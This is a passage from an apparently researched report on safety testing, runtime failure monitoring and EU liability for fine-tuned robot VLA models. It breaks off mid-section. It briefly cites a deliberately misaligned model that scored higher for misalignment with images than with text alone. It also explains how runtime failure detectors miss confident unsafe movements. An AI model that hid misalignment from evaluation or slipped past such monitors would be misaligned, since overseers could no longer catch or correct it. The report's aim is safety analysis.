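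*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, cites simulated experiments in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably preserve safety, and stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour could reduce task success. Fine-tuning can also erase earlier skills, despite the evidence that VLAs resist forgetting. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), π0.5's success on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after fine-tuning on new ones, and on six of them it fell to zero. Mixing in recordings of the model's own earlier runs helped only partly, raising success on the old tasks from 21.4% to 36.0% in one setting.

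It may therefore be better to do the safety training last. Fan and colleagues tried this with a version of π0.5 already trained for the tabletop tasks. From 1,600 of its runs, they built 607 pairs in which both runs succeeded from the same starting position but only one broke a rule, and they trained the model to prefer the safe one. The share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three repetitions, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. An integrator could use the same method for any hazard it can detect automatically in the recordings, but the next round of fine-tuning might undo the gain.

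### The risk assessment and the safety-rated layer

A risk assessment can protect people from a failure whose cause nobody has found. If the integrator assumes that the arm may drop any part at any point on its path, it will move the path away from the worker or fit a guard. The vest's effect then matters much less, even though nobody has discovered it. Of the steps before delivery, the risk assessment has the best chance of dealing with this failure.

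For the solvent, the integrator has to notice that the can and the hot plate are both within the arm's reach. The simplest remedy is to move one of them. For spoken corrections, the integrator should conclude that nobody can rely on them, and put a stop button where the worker can reach it without leaning towards the arm. But an assessment covers only what the integrator knows about, so it would miss a hot plate that the factory added six months after delivery without telling anyone.

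The safety-rated layer would stop only the fast movement, and only if the integrator set the speed limit for the most dangerous part, because a speed that is acceptable for a bolt may be too high for a bracket. In the other three cases, the arm stays within the layer's limits.

Outside assessment would show none of the four failures, because no notified body has to examine a VLA that performs no safety function.

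### What 300 clean acceptance trials show

Before the factory accepts the cell, factory staff and the integrator test it on the real line. If they record no failures in 300 deliveries, the failure rate is probably below 1%, by the 3/n rule. At 600 deliveries a shift, a rate just under 1% would still mean about six failures per shift.

Even this holds only for failures that the testers would have recorded. If they counted only whether the right part arrived, 300 successes could include many unsafe movements, roughly 50 to 75 at the rates Fan and colleagues measured for the fifteen models with tabletop success above 90%. The factory's own rate could be much lower, but counting deliveries would not measure it.

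The trials also cover only the conditions that occur during them. If a condition occurs in a share q of deliveries, the chance that it occurs at least once in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a technician in a vest, this gives:

| How often the vest is in view | Chance of at least one in 300 trials | How often it happens in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 deliveries | 95% | Six times a shift |
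| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About every other shift |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About every 17 shifts |

In the last row, the cell would almost certainly pass its acceptance test and then drop a part within a few weeks. Running 3,000 trials instead of 300 would raise the chance of seeing a vest to only 26%. It is more efficient to deliberately vary clothing, lighting, background noise and the number of people nearby than to repeat almost identical deliveries. This might reveal the vest problem even if nobody had thought to test for it.

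They should also set aside trials for known hazards. If 60 of the 300 deliveries include a dummy hand in the tray and all 60 go well, the failure rate with a hand present is probably below 5%, which is still weak evidence of safety.

Repeated attempts at the test weaken the result further. A model that fails in 1% of deliveries has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If the integrator retrains after each unsuccessful test and tries ten versions that are all equally unreliable, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The factory should therefore ask for the number of versions tested as well as the results of the one that passed.

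### Monitoring the arm in use

A run-time failure detector tries to notice that something is going wrong while the arm is still moving. In the design described in *SAFE* (2025), a small network reads the VLA's internal activity at each step and produces a failure score s(t). The system raises an alarm when

s(t) > μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at the same point, and h(t) is a margin. The operator chooses α, and the method sets the margin so that at most a share α of successful runs should cause an alarm.

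With α at 5%, a cell that makes 600 successful deliveries a shift could have up to 30 false alarms. To bring that down to one, the operator would need an α of about 0.17% and roughly 600 recorded successes to set the margin. The wider margin would also let more real failures through.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only when new runs resemble the recorded ones. Missed hazards are usually more serious for safety. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that a similar guarantee for missed failures would require data on failures, which its method doesn't use. Its detector raises an alarm only if both the scene and the robot's planned action look unusual, which reduces false alarms. An arm that confidently carries a familiar can to a familiar plate might trigger neither condition.

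Researchers usually measure accuracy by how often a detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The SAFE team's detector was about 73% accurate for both π0 and OpenVLA on simulated tasks it had not seen in training. When Ma, Liu and Zhu retested the same design with fewer training tasks, they got 68% for π0 and 55% for OpenVLA. Their own detector, FailureSpot, reached 82% for π0 but only 50% for OpenVLA.

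In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested failure detectors on a physical arm under changed conditions, including clutter, new objects and different lighting. They had fine-tuned the arm's π0 model on 20 demonstrations, much as an integrator might. With this model, the SAFE detector had an F1 score of 0.41. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54.

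A rule that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73. This comparison is harsh on the detector, because more than half of the runs failed and an arm that always stops is useless. With π0-FAST, a related model, the improved detector did beat that rule, 0.81 to 0.77. But neither result would justify relying on such a detector to protect a worker's hand.

These detectors also look for a lack of progress rather than for danger. Ma and colleagues label a moment as a failure when the robot "no longer makes meaningful progress", for instance because it is stuck or has missed an object. An arm that carries solvent straight to the hot plate, or swings a bracket past the worker too fast, is still making progress, so neither movement would count as a failure under this definition. A detector might respond when the arm lets go of a part near a vest, but perhaps too late to prevent the drop.

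People and simple records may be more useful here. A worker will quickly notice if the arm ignores corrections, but this helps only if the problem is easy to report and somebody reads the reports. The log of safety stops is another easy source of evidence. If the safety layer intervenes twice as often after retraining, the integrator should find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Incident reporting and known incidents

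If the arm injures someone, the operator learns of it first. Employers generally have to report serious accidents at work to national authorities. As the cell's manufacturer, the integrator has to correct a cell that doesn't comply with machinery law and tell the authorities if it poses a risk. The AI Act's separate rules on serious incidents apply to high-risk systems, and this cell probably isn't one. The model's developer and other factories whose cells use the same original model might never hear about the accident.

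There appears to be no publicly documented case of a fine-tuned VLA, or any other learned robot policy, injuring an industrial worker. The closest is a set of allegations about Figure AI, an American humanoid robot company. According to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, a former engineer claims that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. The news site Futurism reported in November 2025 that the lawsuit also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator's steel door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep. These claims are unproven, and neither account attributes the punch to fine-tuning.

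The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because factories are still trying out robots with learned policies and near misses can go unreported. Accident records may also omit the information needed to identify a learned policy as the cause. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, from a register of robot accidents, describes a death in 2018. An employee adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, watched the robots complete two cycles without incident, and was struck after stepping closer during the third. The description details the employee's actions but omits what software controlled the robot. In a cell with a VLA, an investigator would also need the exact weights, the instruction and the camera images from the seconds before the accident to trace a failure, such as a dropped bracket, to its trigger, such as a vest.

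### When to test again

Any change to the weights should trigger new safety tests, however small the change or the amount of computing behind it. Other changes can matter too:

| Change | What the integrator should do |
|---|---|
| The developer releases new weights, but the cell keeps the old ones | Find out whether the release fixes a fault that the old weights share |
| The integrator moves the cell to a new original model | Review the risk assessment, then repeat validation and acceptance in full |
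| The integrator or factory retrains the current model | Run the same safety tests on the old and new weights, then repeat the acceptance test |
| A part, tool, camera, light or standard instruction changes, but the weights don't | Review the risk assessment and repeat the tests that the change could affect |
| A near miss or an unexplained safety stop occurs | Reproduce the event safely and add it to the tests |

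Retraining also affects the failure detector. A detector like SAFE reads the model's internal activity, which new weights can change, so the old alarm threshold may no longer indicate failure. *Who Improves the Robot?* likewise warns that old safety labels need to be reassessed against current conditions. If an integrator updates the model but keeps the old detector, the detector may still run normally but catch few failures.

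Comparing two versions takes many trials. If retraining raises the rate of unsafe deliveries from 1% to 3%, the integrator needs about 760 trials with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 trials each, the chance is about 40%. Continuous measurements such as speed, force and distance from a dummy hand can help, because they may show a shift before it causes any failures.

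The tests should give the model the same kind of input it receives in the cell. The deliberately misaligned model that Gulati and Raval trained scored 71 for misalignment with images but only 41 with text alone. Their model did not control a robot, but asking a VLA's language component whether solvent belongs on a hot plate could mislead an integrator in a similar way.

The integrator also needs to keep some tests out of the training data. If it records new demonstrations with one dummy hand and then tests with the same hand in the same glove, the model may pass because it recognises the glove. Testing with a different hand that arrives from another direction halfway through the arm's movement would better show whether the model has learned to avoid people.

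## Who is liable when a fine-tuned robot injures someone?

If the bracket cuts a worker's hand, the EU's new product liability rules let the worker claim compensation from the integrator, whichever company's training caused the accident. The worker may also be able to claim from the model's developer, although machinery law gives the developer almost no duties. Which company's training was at fault matters mostly afterwards, when the two companies argue over how to divide the compensation between them.

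### Preventing injuries and paying for them

Product liability law determines who pays after an injury, and the injured person has to bring the claim. Machinery law and the AI Act instead set out what companies must do to prevent injuries, and authorities can enforce those duties before anyone gets hurt. An integrator can meet all its safety duties and still have to pay, because product liability doesn't depend on fault. Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that it also doesn't depend on whether the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk.

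The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, contains the new rules. They apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still covers older products. The new rules will therefore govern an example cell delivered in January, but if the developer released the weights in 2025, it could argue that the old rules govern its own liability. The text doesn't clearly settle this.

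Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Such a delay can hurt workers, because they generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company.

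The worker can claim for medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows, pain and suffering. Member states may not cap the amount. The factory can't use the Directive to claim for a damaged machine or lost production. An accident insurer that has already paid the worker can bring the claim instead if national law or a contract transfers the worker's rights to it.

### When is the cell defective?

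A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes mistakes that a machine's user makes through "a lack of concentration". A worker who reaches into the tray early on a busy day fits that description. A warning sign would not make an otherwise defective cell safe.

The integrator can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence looks weak for the bracket, since HazardArena had already shown the general problem by April 2026 and a test with a dummy hand could have revealed it. It might be stronger for the arm that drops parts when it sees a high-visibility vest, but having no reason to look for the defect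 would not be enough. The integrator would have to show that the defect was impossible to find.

### Which companies count as manufacturers?

The integrator is the manufacturer of the cell and is liable for any defective component it builds in, including software. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is liable in the same way. Many countries protect employers from damages claims by their own workers in return for compulsory accident insurance. The Directive bars national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability, so it is unclear whether that protection applies when the employer is also the manufacturer.

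The developer's position depends first on whether model weights count as software. Under the Directive, software is a product however a company supplies it, and the recitals mention AI systems. The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book or source code, so a developer could argue that weights are only information. That argument will probably fail, because the weights directly determine what the arm does. Hacker and Holweg also read the Directive as covering AI models.

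If they are right, the developer is liable as a component maker when a defect in its model makes the whole cell defective. It can defend itself mainly by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights, or that the defect comes from the integrator's design of the cell. In the bracket case, the developer would point out that the integrator chose an open tray, bare brackets and demonstrations without hands.

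Free and open-source software is exempt only if its maker develops and supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that releases a VLA for research would usually be exempt, which leaves the integrator liable for any defect in the model. A chip company that gives away weights to attract customers for its hardware is less likely to be exempt, because free supply can still be commercial. The exemption also requires a licence that lets anyone run, change and redistribute the software, so weights with use restrictions may not qualify.

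If the developer is outside the EU, the worker can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. If the integrator downloaded the weights, there may be no importer or representative, except perhaps the integrator itself.

### Who pays after the factory retrains the model

A factory that retrains the model after delivery becomes liable as a manufacturer if the change is a substantial modification. For a robot cell, machinery law defines what counts as substantial. The factory can avoid liability by proving that the injury relates to a part of the cell that the retraining did not affect.

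If the change is not substantial, the factory isn't liable under the Directive, and the result depends on what the integrator allowed:

- **The integrator authorised retraining.** The new weights then count as within its control, so it can't escape by showing that the defect appeared after delivery. It may have to pay for the effects of demonstrations it has never seen.
- **The integrator prohibited retraining.** It can try to prove that the defect came later. If it succeeds, there may be no company liable under the Directive, and the worker has to rely on accident insurance or prove fault under national law. The worker could reply that a cell whose weights anyone can replace was defective from the start.

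Under the same definition of control, a manufacturer keeps control of a product if it "authorises or consents to" someone else's modification of it, and open-weight licences authorise modification. Read literally, this means a developer could not escape liability by blaming an integrator's fine-tuning, even if it did not know the robot cell existed.

Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. Developers could counter that the same applies to fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg assume that the original provider no longer controls the modified model. That is the more sensible result, since a developer can't supervise integrators it doesn't know about. However, a licence that expressly permits fine-tuning is stronger evidence of consent than silence, and courts have yet to rule on the question.

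### What the worker has to prove

The worker has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, which would be very hard with a model that nobody can read. The European Parliament and Council therefore included several rules that help:

1. Once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. For the example cell, this could include the demonstrations, test results and logs.
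2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the cell breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if there was an obvious malfunction. A cell without legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule.
3. If the cell is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the worker only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a relevant factor, and the worker does not have to explain how the model works.

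The defendant can rebut each presumption, and the worker still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The recitals state that the aim is to avoid a reversal of the burden of proof, so Hacker and Holweg go too far in calling the result a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof".

The disclosure rules apply only between the worker and the companies the worker sues, so an integrator that is the only defendant can't use them to get the developer's test results. The worker has a good reason to sue both the integrator and the developer, because each holds evidence that the other may lack.

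### Three possible findings

Suppose the bracket cuts the worker's hand and experts investigate. They could conclude that the original model was already defective, that the defect arose in fine-tuning, or that nobody can tell. If the developer's release was commercial, the likely outcomes are:

| Finding | Who has to compensate the worker | Who can recover the money |
|---|---|---|
| The original model was defective | Integrator and developer, each for the full amount | Integrator from developer, unless it has validly waived that right |
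| The defect arose in fine-tuning | Integrator; developer only on the literal reading of "control" | Normally nobody, so the integrator bears the cost |
| Nobody can tell | Integrator; developer only if the worker shows that its model was probably defective | Integrator from developer, but only if it can prove its case |

In the first case, the worker can choose which company to sue. If a court awards €200,000 and the worker collects it from the integrator, the integrator can sue the developer for a share under national law. If the developer's share is 70%, the integrator would get back €140,000, or nothing if the developer is bankrupt.

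It may be hard to prove that the original model was defective. People can't expect a model released for others to adapt to be as safe as a finished machine. If the model never learned to avoid people's hands, a court might consider it unfinished rather than defective. The developer would have a much weaker argument if it had advertised the model as safe around people, because courts consider how a product is presented.

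When nobody can tell whether the defect came from the original model or the fine-tuning, the worker is in almost as good a position as when the source is known, since the cell was defective either way. The integrator is much worse off, because the Directive's presumptions help people claiming compensation for an injury, while disputes between companies are left to national law. An integrator might be able to use the presumptions in a country where paying the worker transfers the worker's claim to it. Otherwise it has to prove a defect in a model that somebody else trained, so it should keep the original weights, every demonstration and all its test results.

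### Can testing show who is to blame?

Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified model fails, they hold whoever modified it liable. If the original also fails in a "statistically significant number of cases", its provider is liable, and if both parties contributed, both may be liable. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant endangers workers because a company connected it to outdated documents, and the provider of the original model would not be liable.

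This approach suits disputes between companies better than the worker's claim, because the integrator has to compensate the worker even if only the original model was at fault. It also relies too heavily on statistical significance. If the original model puts no brackets on a dummy hand in 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, with five early reaches a shift, the robot would put a bracket on somebody's hand about every seven shifts. An original model that can't yet pick up brackets would also pass the test, but that wouldn't show it was safe.

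Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a provider had not deposited a reference copy, courts would presume that its model was at fault until the provider showed otherwise. The proposal would need new legislation, but it would help integrators that use a model on the developer's servers and can't keep their own copy.

They also want a company to count as a new manufacturer under the Directive whenever modifying a model makes it a new provider under the AI Act. That would depend on the change in risk as well as the amount of computing. Minor fine-tuning would usually leave the company's status unchanged, but fine-tuning on "biased or risky data" would change it, however little computing it took. This test suits the case of the 300 demonstrations without hands better than the Commission's one-third rule does. However, it is meant for general-purpose models,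 which most VLAs probably aren't, and the integrator is the manufacturer of the cell anyway.

### Claims outside the Directive

The worker can also sue under national negligence law, but usually has to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg cite a German ruling that Google had to act once it knew its search engine was suggesting defamatory phrases. By analogy, a developer that learns of an accident might have to warn other users of the same model.

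The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. For robot cells, new rules could help most when the factory retrained the model against instructions and no manufacturer is liable.

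### What a licence disclaimer can do

Under the Directive, no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person, so a developer that supplies its model "as is" can't rely on that term against an injured worker.

A disclaimer may work between businesses. The Directive expressly lets an integrator waive its right to recover money from a software maker that was a micro or small enterprise (roughly, fewer than 50 staff) when it put the software on the market. The European Parliament and Council wanted to protect small software firms and reasoned that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable anyway. A robotics start-up could therefore ask an integrator for this waiver if the start-up is not part of a larger group.

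The Directive contains no such rule for large developers. An integrator could argue that legislators would not have needed a special rule for small firms if firms of any size could agree a waiver. The developer could reply that the Directive leaves other agreements to national law. Even if the developer is right, a court might give less weight to a standard download licence than to a negotiated contract.

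### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Directive, and state law decides most product claims. Many states follow some version of the component-parts rule. In the American Law Institute's 1998 formulation, a component's seller is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it and that integration made the product defective. In the bracket case, a developer that only published weights would have a fairly strong defence, but one whose engineers helped plan the demonstrations would be more exposed to liability.

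An injured employee usually receives workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault but generally bars a lawsuit against the employer. The employee therefore has a reason to sue the integrator or developer instead. Federal workplace safety law also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Authorities can fine employers who break this law, but the fine does not go to the injured employee.

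### Have insurers caught up?

Many American insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it from their policies. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that claims could end in dispute when a policy doesn't mention AI. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers, warns that the new liability law could leave gaps in businesses' cover.

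It can also be unclear which insurance policy should pay. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, Hinton (2026) quotes Yoav Levy, who heads a company that sells monitoring for connected machines. Levy points out that hacking, faulty software and misconfiguration can all cause the same damage, but each may involve a different party and policy. Levy has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point also applies to a defect that could come from either the original model or fine-tuning.

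Some insurers offer cover specifically for robots. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O'Hanlon, 2026) describes a British household policy for humanoids. The policy covers theft, damage, liability and malfunctions, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). A household policy is a poor guide to how an insurer would treat a factory cell with a retrained model. The integrator should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers injuries caused by a model that the integrator has fine-tuned, and by one that a customer retrains after delivery.

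## How should the responsibility be divided?

The integrator should probably remain responsible for the whole cell, as it is under machinery law. The model's developer should take on the few tasks it can do much better than the integrator, such as reporting how its model behaves near people and warning users about faults. Others would give more responsibility to the developer, to anyone who modifies a model, or to all the firms together.

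Industry bodies have said little about how developers and integrators should divide responsibility for safety. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* calls for "clear assignment of liability" but doesn't say who should be liable. Machine builders and unions have mostly argued about which law should apply, so their views bear on the question only indirectly.

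### The integrator answers for the whole cell

Only the integrator knows what the robot arm will carry, where the bench stands and which safeguards surround it. It can also choose between a tray sensor, a cover and a separate chute. If one firm is responsible, an inspector or an injured worker knows whom to ask.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) accept part of this argument in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE. They reason that having a single lead party before sale saves several firms from duplicating compliance work. In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins and McDermid (2026) propose a single "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its setting. The integrator is the natural party to write the safety case for a robot cell.

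Machine builders seem comfortable with this arrangement. VDMA, their German association, wanted machinery law to govern AI in machines and manufacturers to keep the option of assessing their own products. Its position paper doesn't discuss model developers, but self-assessment makes sense only if the manufacturer accepts responsibility for the result. Robot makers also asked for self-declaration while the AI Act was still a proposal, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Proposed new European laws will cause 'severe damage' to industry*.

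The main objection to making the integrator responsible is that it would answer for things it can't control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that naming a downstream firm as a system's owner does not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which firms see little of the supply chain because they have no contract with the companies there. An integrator that downloads a VLA may have no agreement with its developer beyond the licence.

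Defenders can reply that the integrator chose the model and can design the cell as if the arm will do the worst thing it physically can. Designing this way works for hazards the integrator has identified, but not for the bracket left edge up, which nobody foresaw. The integrator could also refuse models that come without safety information, but Kube and colleagues found that only 11 of 324 models met any safety criterion, so it would have few to choose from.

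### The developer carries more

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that rules for the original developers will be necessary. Such rules would require developers to consider how others might modify a model, identify which modifications raise the risk too far, and add safeguards where feasible. Williams et al. are mainly concerned about the misuse of general models for weapons or deepfakes, but their argument also applies to robots. A developer that fixes a fault in the original weights fixes it for every integrator that adopts the new version.

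There is also an economic argument for sharing liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, which assigns liability to whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that bears no liability is likely to invest too little in safety. Both the developer and the integrator could have prevented the bracket injury, which is a reason to hold both liable rather than move the whole burden to the developer.

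Heer reports in *Safety and security demand robust governance* that some in the robot industry also want tighter controls at the developer's end, over training data and model updates, although their main concern is hacking.

One objection to making developers liable is that they would pass on the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which making the provider liable can raise the fees that downstream firms pay without changing safety investment or profits. But that version of the model assumes the provider charges by use. The developer of a free VLA has no fee to raise, so it would have to test more, accept the risk or stop offering the VLA.

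Williams and colleagues raise the more serious concern that developers might respond by banning modifications or monitoring their customers closely. Many of the possible duties are also impractical for open models, because a developer can't revoke weights that people have already downloaded. The best reply is to limit the developer's duties to work before release, such as testing and documentation, and to warnings afterwards, since neither requires control over the integrator.

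### Whoever modifies a model has duties of its own

If only developers have duties, a regulator cannot act directly against someone who makes a model dangerous by modifying it. Williams and colleagues add that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do. The duties they consider for modifiers include registration, updated documentation, safety tests and incident reports.

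They still have doubts about regulating modifiers directly. There are many of them. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. The costs would be hardest on small firms, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules. Regulators would have more firms to supervise, and there might not be enough experts to write and check all the safety cases.

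Most of these doubts are weaker for robot cells. Integrators are already manufacturers under machinery law, so a duty to test the fine-tuned model would not place them under a new set of rules. The duty would, however, newly cover factories that retrain a model without making a substantial modification, since they currently need no new assessment. The shortage of expertise remains a problem.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance, rules for developers, and duties for modifiers only if harm continues. They sketch a filter for deciding which modifiers to include. Applied to the example cell, it gives these answers:

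1. Do the rules already cover the original model? Probably not, because the VLA outputs only movements. The filter would stop here.
2. Did the integrator knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards? No, it only recorded people-free demonstrations.
3. Did it have another reason to expect unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, much greater ability at high-risk tasks or heavy use of computing? Only if the developer had warned it.

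The first question is a sensible filter for powerful general models, but it would miss a robot that becomes dangerous through training on 300 harmless demonstrations. Even without that question, the result would depend on whether the developer had issued a warning. Duties for modifiers therefore work much better if developers have to share what they know.

### Aircraft, medicines and food

In the US and EU, a firm that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. If it adds winglets to save fuel, it has to test how they affect the whole aircraft. Changes that don't appreciably affect features such as weight, balance or strength count as minor, while an extensive redesign may need a new type certificate.

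The aviation approach is a better model for fine-tuning than a computing threshold, because it classifies a change by its effect rather than the effort behind it. But an aircraft modifier starts from an approved design, while the integrator starts from a VLA that no authority has approved. Engineers can also calculate much of what a winglet does to a wing, but nobody can calculate how 300 demonstrations will change a VLA's behaviour near a person's hand.

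Generic drugs are a less useful comparison, because a generic is supposed to be the same as the original, while an integrator fine-tunes a model to make it different. Makers of generics have to show equivalence to the original, which in the US includes the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modified model could similarly have to match the original on safety benchmarks. But if the original VLA was unsafe near hands, a fine-tuned version could match it and still be dangerous. Williams and colleagues also mention using "an agreed standard" instead, which would avoid this problem.

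The food industry offers two simpler ideas. American makers of food additives have to supply directions for safe use, and a model developer could do the same. EU food businesses must record whom they bought from and whom they supplied. An integrator could easily record which weights it started from, but a developer that allows anonymous downloads can't list its customers.

### Everyone shares responsibility

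Meyers and colleagues want the law to be neutral about how firms organise the supply chain. They would keep one lead party before sale, but after sale they would require every firm to share the information others need to meet their duties and resolve incidents. An authority could then ask any firm in the chain for answers. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, and large suppliers may well prefer flexible principles to detailed duties. CERRE states that the supporting members bear no responsibility for the content.

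One argument against fixed roles is that harm often takes a form nobody expected, and the roles then encourage firms to blame each other. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar position on AI in general. It would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The US robot safety standard, which already had parts on robots and integration, now has a third on the everyday use of robot cells (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

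The European federation of industrial unions, industriAll Europe, wants consistent rules across AI, machinery and cybersecurity law, and wants workers involved throughout design and deployment. Involving workers could have helped in the example cell, because the person at the bench could have told the integrator that people reach into the tray early.

If all the firms are responsible, each may wait for another to act. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a table that assigns every safety step and type of incident to exactly one accountable owner, even if several firms do the work. In the example cell, the developer could be accountable for faults in the original weights, the integrator for the tests after fine-tuning, and the factory for reporting near misses. A complete table should prevent arguments about who decides, though it doesn't ensure that the owners will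 decide well.

A general duty to cooperate may also be too vague to help a small integrator against a large developer. Meyers and colleagues prefer principles with official guidance because written agreements with every supplier would be burdensome. They accept that enforcement and dispute resolution need more work. For robot models, a right to specific documents would probably be more useful than a right to cooperation.

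The cost of an injury is hard to divide when nobody can tell whose training caused it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted sites, so that each contributor would owe a share and would have to prove any claim that it owes less. This would help the integrator, which otherwise has to prove a defect in somebody else's model. But a developer could end up paying for injuries caused by fine-tuning it never saw, so the paper also argues that developers should owe less when a downstream firm removes safeguards.

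### Who can find a fault most cheaply?

This depends on where the fault comes from. For one that is already in the original model, the developer is the cheaper tester if

C_D < N · C_I

Here C_D is the cost of testing once at the developer, C_I is the cost of the same test at one integrator, and N is the number of integrators. If the developer's test costs €500,000 and an integrator's costs €5,000, testing at the developer is cheaper once more than 100 integrators use the model. These figures are illustrative, but popular open models are likely to pass the break-even point. If developers leave all testing to integrators, each integrator would have to pay to look for the same faults, and most probably won't.

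The integrator can test for faults caused by fine-tuning at lower cost than the developer can, however many customers the developer has, because the developer has neither the demonstrations used for fine-tuning nor the resulting weights.

In the bracket case, detection is cheapest when the integrator and the developer share responsibility. A test with a dummy hand is cheap for the integrator to run but hard to think of. A developer that has seen its model reach towards people could put that test on a list for every integrator. Duties for modifiers assign the second test to the right firm, and requiring developers to share such information would make it much more likely that somebody runs it.

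### Can a developer promise anything about a model others will retrain?

The foundation model's developer can't promise that the retrained model will be safe. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) found that when models were trained to meet a fairness standard, later fine-tuning could undo this, to the detriment of other goals. The experiment did not involve robots, but there is no obvious reason why a robot's caution near people should be more durable.

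The same weights can produce different movements in a new cell. A VLA typically outputs scaled numbers, which other software converts into distances. An output of 0.5 moves the arm 1 centimetre if the software's settings equate 1 with 2 centimetres, but 5 centimetres if they equate 1 with 10. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) therefore proposes checking the weights and settings together, and recording both in a manifest. A mismatch is strong evidence that the cell isn't running the intended policy, but a match doesn't show that the task is safe.

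A developer can make a conditional promise about how its model will behave after fine-tuning. It could fine-tune the model on several typical sets of demonstrations, repeat each run with different random seeds, and publish how often the arm moved towards an occupied tray before and after fine-tuning. Repetition matters because Jang and colleagues got very different models from identical data. Williams and colleagues also suggest "buffers", extra safety margins that allow for likely modifications. The developer would state the range of fine-tuning it had tested, so an integrator that went beyond that range would know the results no longer applied.

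This weakens the objection to giving developers more duties, but it also shows how limited those duties have to be. The developer also has to publish results on how cautious the original model is, because a promise that its caution will survive adaptation is meaningless if it has none.

### Can small integrators do the testing?

Integrators can do some of the testing themselves. Detecting a rise in unsafe deliveries from 1% to 3% takes 760 trials on each of the two versions being compared. At one trial a minute, that is about 25 hours, or just over three working days. Most integrators could manage this for a new cell, but they might skip it after the fifth small retraining. They couldn't run the 1.9 million trials needed to support a claim of performance level d, so the law shouldn't require them to rely on the model for safety at that level.

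Two methods could make the comparison cheaper:

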